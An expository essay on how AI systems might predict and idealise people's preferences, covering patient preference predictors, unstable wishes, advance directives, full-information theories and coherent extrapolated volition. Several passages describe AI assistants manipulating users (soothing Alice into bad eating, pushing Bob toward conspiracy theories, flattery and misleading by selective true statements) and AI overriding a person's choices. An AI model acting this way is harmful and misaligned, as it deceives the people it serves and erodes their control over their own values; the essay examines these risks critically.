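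Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal for a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. They suggested surveying large numbers of people, finding which characteristics go with which treatment wishes, and using those patterns to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents a working version, trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. Its models were up to 70.6% accurate in predicting whether participants would want resuscitation. Even the simplest, which used only demographic data, was more accurate than the participants' partners.

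### Language models as predictors

Some critics objected that a prediction based on age, sex and religion doesn't respect patients, because it ignores their own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised predictor that would answer this objection. They would train a language model further on text by or about the patient, then use it to predict what the patient would choose. They cite a study where a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. An early prototype of the medical predictor agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

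These figures come from different questions, so they don't rank the methods. They do suggest that personal information helps, and one experiment shows how much a model may need. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4, a much older model, some of the treatment choices made by 50 synthetic patients and had it predict others by the same patients. They had generated the patients' answers from those of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time after seeing five choices and 64% after seeing ten. It improved little after that, reaching about 70% with 28 choices, which is no better than a typical surrogate.

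A newer model predicts people's preferences well without any personal information. Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) quotes research in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This may show only that the model can identify the more popular choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life in a pair. Two people picked at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always picks the popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Such a model is wrong about the other 30%, who most need a helper who knows them.

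*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the personalised predictor doesn't escape this problem. Producing text that resembles a patient's writing differs from predicting her medical choices. If she wrote about ventilators or her religious views on dying, someone could read what she wrote; otherwise, the model has to rely on what people like her tend to say. The argument seems incomplete, because nobody at a bedside has time to read twenty years of email. But it does support having the predictor show the passages it relied on, so that a doctor or relative can check them.

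Predictions about motives are harder to check than predictions about choices. In the evaluation of *Behavior Latticing*, the method for inferring why people do what they do, people rated its inferences as much deeper than a rival method's (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). Those users could read the inferences and disagree. As Earp and colleagues acknowledge, an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may answer differently than they would have before falling ill. Researchers therefore mostly test predictors on the answers competent people give to hypothetical questions. They could also study patients who are close to losing the ability to decide, and ask them again if they recover, but the illness may still have changed their answers.

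### Wishes that don't stay the same

A prediction that perfectly matches a person's answer today may be wrong next month. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or treatment preferences at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

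That measure counts any change, even one that the patient reverses a week later, so asking more often will find more changes. Some wishes are much steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% gave a stable answer about how important it was to extend their life, but at least 80% did for each of five other aims, such as being comfortable and staying independent. An AI could therefore rely more on what a patient said about comfort than about living longer, though her view on living longer often matters more to the decision.

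Asking people about their preferences may change those preferences. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent over five rounds of scenarios to make care decisions for them, and nine revised at least one preference along the way. One of them sharply lowered the pain and cost they would accept after thinking about resuscitation as a burden. An AI that stopped after one round would have learned that person's first answer, which was probably a worse guide than their last.

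### Why a correct forecast doesn't settle what to do

An AI that could predict every later desire perfectly still wouldn't know which ones to serve, because a predictable desire can be a malfunction. If it foresees that a man will want to send his savings to a fraudster next Tuesday, it has a reason to warn him now and no reason to have the transfer ready.

If an AI correctly predicts what a woman would choose and acts before she chooses, she still hasn't made the decision. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether patients care more about which treatment they get or about who decides. The answer may differ between a patient in a coma and someone who could be asked.

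The third difficulty is that an AI's own behaviour can make its forecast come true. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat vegetables. It soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

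### A model in which desires change

Researchers usually model an agent acting over time as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ (theta). Each θ covers everything that affects how a person judges events, including beliefs and emotions, and each has its own reward function, R_θ. The probabilities then take this form:

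T(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

The AI's action can change both the world and the person's mind. Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. In it, the same burger can score badly according to the Alice who made the rule and well according to the Alice who dropped it. If no way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose whose scores to add up. Three obvious choices correspond to Alice's past, present and later selves:

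| Self served | Name in the model | What the AI maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Past | Initial reward | The sum of R_θ₀, the scores given by her first θ |
| Present | Real-time reward | The sum of R_θₜ, each step scored by her θ at that step |
| Later | Final reward | The sum of R_θ_H, every step scored by her last θ |

The assistant needs only a good record of Alice's instruction to serve her past self. It refuses the burger today and would still refuse if her doctor had given her the all-clear. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie likes while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought goes on encouraging them. Serving the earlier self can also produce a later self who dislikes the result. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that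 served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Although ordering the burger when Alice asks for it sounds more respectful, an AI that serves present Alice benefits from making her easier to please, because it adds up her scores over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues show this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because present Bob objects, and gains 100 from the changed Bob for each later one. It is ahead by the third, so its best strategy is to make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement are implicitly pursuing something close to this objective.

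To serve later Alice, the assistant would have to forecast her final desires, but those depend on what the assistant does. It can satisfy the objective by changing Alice so that she approves of everything, because the objective ignores her earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, where flattery and hiding information can both raise the ratings.

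They consider five other objectives, and each has its own way of failing:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become if the AI had done nothing | The AI can't aim for better desires than the person would have developed anyway, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The present self, but the AI may not alter how desires develop | Often leaves the AI nothing it may do |
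| Myopic reward | The present self, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and clickbait still pays off in one step |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct, such as Yudkowsky's better-informed one | Someone has to pick that self, and serving it can still change the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | One dissenting self can block any action |

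ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight and the only one that guarantees no self ends up worse off than if the AI had done nothing. But doing nothing can favor one self over another. If Alice tells her assistant to order a burger and it does nothing, her past self gets what she wanted and her present self doesn't. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice.

Their examples are simple and prove only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each one changes, which makes the result stronger, since even full knowledge leaves the choice open. The mathematics would be the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced by an unfamiliar kind of music that Bob grew to love, but most people would welcome that change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often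 help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Noise, learning or a change of heart

The model treats every change in what someone wants as a new reward function, but people also give different answers because they are tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many years they would gain. The study covers 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

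When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when the comparison was hard, with several considerations on each side. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew.

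This made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures and compared the 153 who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2, an old and small language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was smaller, at 5 points, only because it predicted everyone less accurately. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

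How an AI should treat a changed answer depends on why it changed. If the person was distracted, the change is noise, and the AI should average over it. If she has clarified her views by working through hard cases, her later answers express her values better, and the AI should follow them. If she has come to care about different things, each answer expressed her values when she gave it, and averaging them would produce a policy she has never held.

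The choices alone often don't show which of these has happened. The steadier participants in the kidney study tended to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have discovered what mattered to them, or become bored and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The timing of changes should help a little too, because someone who switches back and forth within an hour is more likely to be guessing than someone who switches once and sticks to it.

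The causes of a change can also be informative. In one trial that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards comfort care. A doctor can explain the prognosis to patients who misunderstand it and see whether their preferences change. Hopelessness is harder to interpret, because it may distort a patient's judgement or reflect an accurate view of what is coming.

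### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

When both desires are sincere, someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later one has authority. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this harder by weakening the idea that both desires belong to one person in any deep sense. On his view, what matters in survival is psychological connection through memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. The weaker the connection, the more an instruction to one's later self resembles an instruction to somebody else. This changes little for Alice, because the passing of a few months and eating a burger leave nearly all of her connections intact, but it matters far more for someone with advanced dementia.

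The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a different difficulty, posed by what she calls *transformative experiences*. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what this will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about most. She can't rely on her present preferences, because she formed them without that knowledge, or simply defer to her later ones, because the choice itself will create them. Paul suggests that such a decision may depend on whether the woman wants to find out who she would become.

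Suppose an AI with data on millions of parents correctly predicts that a woman who doesn't want children would be glad she had them if she did, and glad she stayed childless if she didn't. Since she would approve of either choice afterward, her later approval can't decide between them. The forecasts are still worth telling her, but they don't show that her present reluctance is an error.

Doctors face a practical version of the problem with *advance directives*, in which people state how they want to be treated if they later lose the ability to decide. In *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection*, Pattinson describes a woman called Cuc who, early in her Alzheimer's disease, refused all future life-saving treatment. She has since lost most of her memory. She reads a book from a different place each day, paints the same picture over and over, and seems extremely happy. Now she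 has a chest infection and needs antibiotics.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat Cuc, because she thinks doctors should serve the patient's present interests and that a profoundly changed patient isn't bound by her predecessor's views. The philosopher Allen Buchanan would also treat her, because she is still a person and he thinks imposing someone else's will on a person is a kind of subjugation. But he thinks the refusal would regain its authority once she had declined so far that she was no longer a person. On his view, the directive would have no force while she was happily painting and would take effect after she had lost even that.

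Under English law, doctors don't have to decide whether Cuc is still the same person. Pattinson thinks the law is right to reject the identity objection, pointing out that nobody escapes their debts or crimes through a change of personality. A valid refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors if it is explicit, written, signed and witnessed and applies to the situation. The refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think the patient failed to anticipate something that would have changed her decision. So the doctors still have to predict whether the earlier Cuc would have refused antibiotics if she had known she would be happy. Pattinson thinks her blanket refusal suggests that she objected to being kept alive with dementia at all, not just to suffering.

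*When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* (Dowie, 2024) accepts Parfit's account of identity but still defends advance directives, comparing them to contracts such as life insurance that take effect after the person who signed no longer exists. The doctor made a commitment to the earlier patient, and the later patient has the same body and the same social and legal identity, which gives the doctor a reason to keep it. The argument is less convincing as a reply to Dresser, who worries about the contented woman who would die and can't agree to the contract or renegotiate it. Dowie also argues that an early death may spare such a patient worse suffering later, but that is a prediction about her welfare and would apply even if she had never signed anything.

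Unlike Cuc, Alice can still decide, which makes her more like Eve, another of Pattinson's patients. Before a brain injury, Eve was a vegan man called Evan who refused any heart valve taken from an animal. Eve eats meat, remembers nothing of Evan's life, and wants the animal valve. Since she is competent, her present choice counts and the old refusal is irrelevant, whether or not she is the same person as Evan. By this standard, Alice's assistant should order the burger.

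But competent people sometimes want to bind themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and philosophers call agreements like this *Ulysses contracts*. His orders make sense because he correctly predicts that the song will overpower his judgement. Alice may have been predicting the same thing about a bad evening and a burger advert. If her request comes from the temptation she foresaw, her earlier instruction was meant for this moment, but it probably no longer reflects what she wants if the request comes from something she didn't foresee, such as good test results. The assistant could have avoided much of this by asking at the start how she wanted it to handle a change of mind. She might have chosen a day's delay, by the end of which most cravings would have passed but a real decision would still stand.

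### Whether a fair process makes a change legitimate

It may be easier to judge how someone's desires changed than to decide which self has authority. A new desire would then deserve respect if it arose legitimately. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits of this kind on how AI systems may influence what people want. The person's values should stay coherent and rest on sound evidence, and the person should endorse them on reflection. The influence should also not be manipulative, and it should leave the person better able to act under uncertainty.

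This explains what went wrong with Alice better than any comparison of her selves does. Her change of mind is legitimate if she relaxes about fast food because a doctor has examined her and found nothing wrong, but not if she relaxes because her assistant told her that the salt in burgers is harmless. She ends up wanting the same meal either way, so the two cases differ only in how she came to want it.

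The rule can't require that nothing influence Alice. Kanwal and Tran cite a long line of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions. For example, people favour a treatment more when doctors give its survival rate than when they give its death rate, even though the odds are the same. An assistant has to describe the options somehow. Schools and public health campaigns also set out to change what people want, often with good reason, but they do so openly, and parents and voters can object. An assistant that talks to Alice alone every evening faces no such check.

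Kanwal and Tran's criteria are also less independent than they look. A cult member's values may be more coherent than most people's, and someone who leaves the cult may be confused for years. Someone has to judge whether a belief rests on sound evidence, and that may be the AI. Endorsement on reflection is particularly weak evidence when the AI caused the change, because the final Alice does endorse what happened to her. If an AI could use her approval to justify whatever produced it, it would in effect be following Carroll and colleagues' final reward objective.

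In the hardest version, the assistant never lies. It gives Alice true, reassuring facts and leaves out the worrying ones, or mentions them when she is busy. Together its messages mislead her, even though checking each one separately would reveal nothing false. One way to detect this is to ask what the assistant would have said if the facts had been different. Alice has reason to believe a doctor's good news if the doctor would also have told her bad news. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction would have reassured her either way, so its reassurance is no evidence about her health, even when it is correct. Developers can test for this by simulating users with justified and unjustified worries and checking whether the system responds to them differently.

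However, a desire that came from a bad process isn't necessarily a malfunction. Suppose an app tricks a man into taking up running with false claims about his heart, and two years later he knows about the trick and loves running anyway. He has a complaint against the app, but an AI that tried to restore his old dislike of exercise would be interfering with him a second time, and he could reasonably say that the desire to run is now his own. The way a desire arose can give an AI grounds to tell the person about it and ask again what they want, but their informed answer should count for more than the desire's origin.

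## Testing a desire by what the person would want if better informed

An AI can't always give someone the facts and see whether their desire changes. The person may be unconscious or in a hurry, or the facts may take years of study to understand. In these cases, the AI can only predict whether the desire would change by using *idealisation*, which means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, better reasoning or more time.

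Suppose Fred wants to put his savings into a restaurant. To test this desire, the AI starts with a model of Fred, including his tastes and temperament. It adds facts he lacks, such as how many new restaurants close within a few years and what hours their owners work. It also corrects his reasoning, because he has been judging the odds by the restaurants he eats in, which are the ones that survived. Then it predicts whether this better-informed Fred would still want the restaurant. The AI treats the desire as one of his values if he would, and as a malfunction if he wouldn't.

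Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this test to John Stuart Mill's view that the better of two options for someone is the one they would prefer, moral considerations aside, if they were fully acquainted with both. Philosophers who developed the idea call their theories *full-information* accounts of what is good for a person. On these accounts, better information can add desires as well as remove them. Sobel points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating some.

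### Brandt's treatment and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the moments when they bear on the desire, and nobody praises, scolds or rewards them during the process. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. For example, a man may avoid all dogs because one bit him as a child. His fear is irrational if it would fade once he reminded himself, each time he met a dog, how rarely dogs bite.

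Brandt's test counts only the facts available at the time. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate over full-information theories, quotes Don Loeb's objection that this makes a person's good depend on the science of their day. For example, a smoker's desire to smoke could easily have passed the test in 1920.

Peter Railton's 1986 version of the test is to ask what the person, if fully informed, would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

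Railton's extra step matters because an informed person has different needs. If Fred knew which box held the diamond, he would have no reason to look inside the boxes first, so an AI that copied those desires would conclude that looking is pointless. But if the informed Fred were advising someone who didn't know, he would tell them to look.

Brandt and Railton can also disagree about Fred's cigarettes. Suppose Fred pictures a diseased lung every time he reaches for the packet, and after a year the craving is as strong as ever. Brandt accepted that a desire is rational if no amount of fact can shift it, so Fred's craving would count as rational. Railton would ask whether an informed Fred would want the actual Fred to have that craving, and the informed Fred probably wouldn't.

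### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky adds changes of character to changes of knowledge. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do on behalf of humankind as a whole, and he sums it up in a sentence with eight clauses:

| Clause | What the AI takes into account |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Facts that people lack, such as which box holds the diamond |
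| Thought faster | What people would conclude with more time or greater intelligence |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Changes that people would make to themselves if they could |
| Had grown up farther together | How people influence each other, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell |
| Converges rather than diverges | Whether the future is predictable; where it isn't, the AI leaves options open |
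| Cohere rather than interfere | How strong and clear people's wishes are; a strong wish held by 10% might counter a weak, confused one held by 60% |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Which of their own desires people would want the AI to count |
| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted | Whether people would want to rewrite or replace the whole procedure |

Yudkowsky imagines the AI estimating how a person's opinions would change if they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, and grew up for another fifty years. He wants the result to be a matter of fact that the AI could predict well or badly. He also expects that some predictions about a whole population could be much more reliable than predictions about one individual, which is a problem for anyone who uses his method to judge a single person's desires.

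He offers three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

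The distance is short if a glance at the accounts would put Fred off restaurants, and at least medium if he would need three years in a kitchen to see the problem. Taking into account his wish to be a better person can make him harder or easier to predict. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may be undecided about thousands of smaller things, while someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

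### Fred's wish to kill Steve

In Yudkowsky's hardest example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up this reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in celestial beings. The AI also predicts that if Fred hated Steve less, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he ever had it.

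Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance judgement. He suspects that if people routinely edited their own feelings, they would see Fred's later horror the same way they see his regret at picking the wrong box.

Fred's predicted horror isn't enough by itself to show that his desire is a malfunction. An AI might also predict that a father would regret the years he spent looking after his daughter if he loved her less, but nobody would call his devotion a malfunction. Turning down Fred's hatred is a fair test only because Fred himself wants to be rid of it and thinks it a bad reason to kill. If he came from a family that believed in vendettas, and he was proud of hating Steve, the AI would not have these grounds for turning his hatred down.

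The conclusion is also easier to accept because Steve's life is at stake. Yudkowsky says he would refuse to kill Steve whatever Fred wanted, and asks only whether doing so would help Fred. The same reasoning is harder to accept when nobody would die. Suppose Fred wants to leave a choir and says the rehearsals are too long, but the real reason is that he can't stand Steve, who also sings in it. Fred disapproves of grudges and would stay if he didn't have one. That doesn't mean his assistant should refuse to send his resignation. He may reasonably prefer leaving now to spending another year trying to get over his grudge.

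### When to stop extrapolating

Yudkowsky wouldn't let a human friend reason about Fred in this way. He says friends should defer to Fred once he has heard them out, which limits people to short-distance extrapolations, with exceptions such as parents and children. He lets an AI go further because he thinks the limit is due to human failings.

But AI systems can also extrapolate badly. They often mispredict even simple medical choices, and predicting what Fred would think after years of education is surely harder. For now, an assistant should probably follow the rule for friends.

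Yudkowsky's other restraint is that extrapolated selves should find it easier to stop something than to start it. Spread, muddle and distance should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He writes that this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to urge them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

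The difference is clearer in another of his examples, where Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how to build one, and different possible Freds would build different ones. But he clearly wouldn't want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules would make it too hard to fix the programmers' mistakes. So he mostly moved the rules out of the AI's starting instructions and into a list of arrangements humanity might choose later.

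For a single person, the rule about saying no is helpful as long as it restrains the AI. If an assistant is about to sell Fred's house, the predicted objections of a wiser Fred are an excellent reason to wait. But if Fred is about to buy a motorcycle, the same kind of objection would stop him from doing what he chose. The cheesecake example is like the motorcycle case, because the AI prevents people from acting. Saying no to Fred's own plans requires at least as much evidence as saying yes, because he suffers the consequences if the prediction is wrong.

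### Lives that nobody can compare

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because nobody could be informed in the way it requires. Gwern outlines the argument as follows. Suppose Fred is choosing between running a restaurant and entering a monastery. Reading about the two lives may not inform him fully, since people learn some things about a life only by living it, so he would have to live both.

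If a man runs a restaurant, then becomes a monk, and remembers everything, he enters the monastery as a former restaurateur, so he can't find out what monastic life is like for someone who has never run a restaurant. If he forgets the first life before starting the second, he can experience both properly, but he judges each from the perspective he has while living it. When those judgements conflict, they have to be weighed against each other, and the theory provides no way to do that.

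Gwern replies that Sobel's argument assumes an ideal judge who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet, and that the objection is much weaker without this assumption. A commenter on the outline adds that Sobel expects too much precision. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives may not be comparable. Many other comparisons remain easy, such as another commenter's example of a day spent reading a good book and a day under attack from angry baboons.

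These replies seem good enough for most purposes, because an AI rarely needs a complete ranking of lives. To predict whether Fred would still want the restaurant after seeing the accounts, it doesn't need to predict whether he would like living in a monastery. But a desire to leave a religion or a marriage, or to emigrate for good, involves a choice between whole ways of living. If a person's informed selves would disagree about that choice, the AI has no basis for calling the desire a malfunction, whichever way the person decides.

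### Why idealise at all

Many defenders of the theory are *subjectivists*, who hold that things are good for a person because the person desires them. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges them to explain why they should prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have.

He compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Improving Fred's desires likewise makes sense if they help him detect what is good for him. But subjectivists deny that anything is good for him until he desires it, so on their view his desires have nothing to detect.

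Subjectivists who rely on actual desires get absurd results. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they're incompatible. Marrying him wouldn't be good for her. Subjectivists who rely on informed desires avoid this result, but Enoch suspects them of adjusting the theory to produce answers they already believed on other grounds.

In reply, Sobel defends idealisation, though not every full-information theory, by comparing it to a careful ice-cream tasting. The tasters cleanse their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavours in different orders so that they respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used that morning. They take these precautions even though nobody thinks there is a correct favourite flavour to detect. Sobel thinks informed desires likewise have authority because they are responses to what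 the option is really like.

Enoch also exempts theories that openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that several leading full-information theories do this. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders both overlook that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory.

Sobel's reply justifies a limited kind of idealisation. If Fred imagines that restaurant owners spend their evenings chatting with guests, an AI can reasonably ask what he would want if he knew about the blocked drains and tax returns. But making the imagined Fred calmer, kinder or more consistent doesn't correct his beliefs about running a restaurant. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wished we were therefore needs a separate defence, and the obvious one is that Fred wants those changes.

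### Opposite verdicts on one desire

That defence leads to a problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to idealisation, calls circularity. If the AI should idealise Fred in the way he wishes, it has to know which of his wishes to use. His present wishes may rest on mistakes. It can't use his idealised wishes, because nobody knows what they are until someone has picked a procedure for idealising him. The idealised Fred's later approval doesn't help much either, just as Alice's later contentment couldn't justify what her assistant had done to her.

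Yudkowsky says that an AI can't sensibly ask how Fred would define wisdom if he were wiser, because the question is circular. It can instead ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting Fred the same question, and so on, tracking how far each version is from the original. This avoids the circularity, but the answer may depend on where the AI starts and on the order of the steps.

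Suppose two careful teams test Fred's wish for a restaurant by giving simulated versions of him the same facts. One team believes in making facts vivid, as Brandt did. Its Fred lives through a typical month of running the restaurant, with burned hands, unpaid bills and a full dining room on Saturday night, and ends up wanting the restaurant more than ever. The other team believes that people should make big decisions calmly. Its Fred reads a diary and the accounts of the same month in a quiet room, waits a week, and decides to keep his job.

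The team that made the facts vivid reports that the desire is a value, while the team that used the quiet room reports that it is a malfunction. Fred has no false beliefs and makes no logical errors under either method. More facts about restaurants wouldn't show which team is right, because the teams disagree about whether excitement helps people see what they want or distorts it. An AI that used only one of the methods would report a clear answer, and nobody would notice that the choice of method had produced it.

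A similar problem arises with groups. Stuart Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* observes that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but that each one's ideal world would be hell for the others. The result could therefore depend on whether the AI looks for agreement before or after extrapolating what each person would want. Armstrong thinks it would be much better to look for agreement first. One reply in the discussion is that extrapolation might help, because people have tended to cooperate more over time. The possible versions of one person may well also differ more the further the AI extrapolates.

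Carlsmith considers two responses to this indeterminacy. One is to hope that all reasonable procedures would agree if they ran for long enough, but there seems to be little evidence either way. The other is to accept some disagreement and rely on what the procedures have in common. Hardly any plausible version of Fred would want to spend his life eating bricks, so an AI could be fairly confident that a sudden appetite for bricks is a malfunction. Yudkowsky similarly would let the AI try more than one plausible definition of "want", within strict limits, but it must not force an answer if none of them gives a coherent one. On this approach, the AI should treat the two teams' disagreement about the restaurant as the useful result and leave the decision to Fred.

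Even if every idealised Fred agreed, the actual Fred wouldn't have to obey them. Carlsmith also worries about passivity, because people who treat an idealised self as the authority on their values are always trying to guess what somebody else would choose, and never choose for themselves. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. He prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers.

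Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says that humanity's extrapolated volition has no moral authority, that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it, and that people should invent their own philosophies. But the AI he proposes could still act on the extrapolation even when people disagreed with it, which an adviser couldn't do.

Full-information tests also don't account for people who don't want the information. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, choose not to take the genetic test. Suppose an AI worked out what a woman who had declined the test would want if she knew her result, and began steering her towards early retirement. It would be overriding her decision not to find out, and she might guess the result from its advice.

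### A floor in place of an ideal self

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a test that depends less on hypothetical people. They argue that developers shouldn't train AI to match people's aggregated preferences, because people reward flattery, spread false news and often tolerate corruption. They want a "floor" that no user or culture can negotiate away. Its objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful.

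Each part of the floor can be checked without relying on anyone's preferences. Evaluators can compare an AI's factual claims with reality and its advice with the results. They can test its honesty by checking whether its stated confidence matches its internal estimates. The standard for lawfulness is whether rules apply predictably and impersonally, which an unjust law can still meet.

Above the floor is a wide band of legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation. A value belongs in the band if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and if an AI could adopt either side without breaking the floor. Within the band, Kazeev and Phan want an AI to present the range of reasonable views or adapt its advice to the people it serves. (They put simple conventions, such as date formats, in a separate category, where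 the AI should just fit in.)

They think this improves on coherent extrapolated volition, which still defines the right answer as what people would want. They point out that accuracy and competence are already part of "knew more, thought faster", and that evaluators can check them today. The proposals could conflict over honesty. If idealised humanity approved of some lies told out of kindness, an AI following humanity's volition would tell them, but the floor forbids them.

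Kazeev and Phan expect deception to be tempting, because exaggerated confidence in a treatment helps patients stick to it and leaving something out may get someone to drop a doomed business plan. An AI still couldn't lie to Fred to put him off the restaurant, even for his own good. But it could choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor does, and that would leave it considerable influence.

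For questions of fact, the floor avoids most of the objections to idealisation. Finding out how many restaurants fail doesn't require comparing whole lives. Enoch's objection about the watch doesn't apply either, because the failure rate doesn't depend on what Fred wants, so a better method has something independent to track. The AI also doesn't need to know whether an idealised Fred would approve of the arithmetic.

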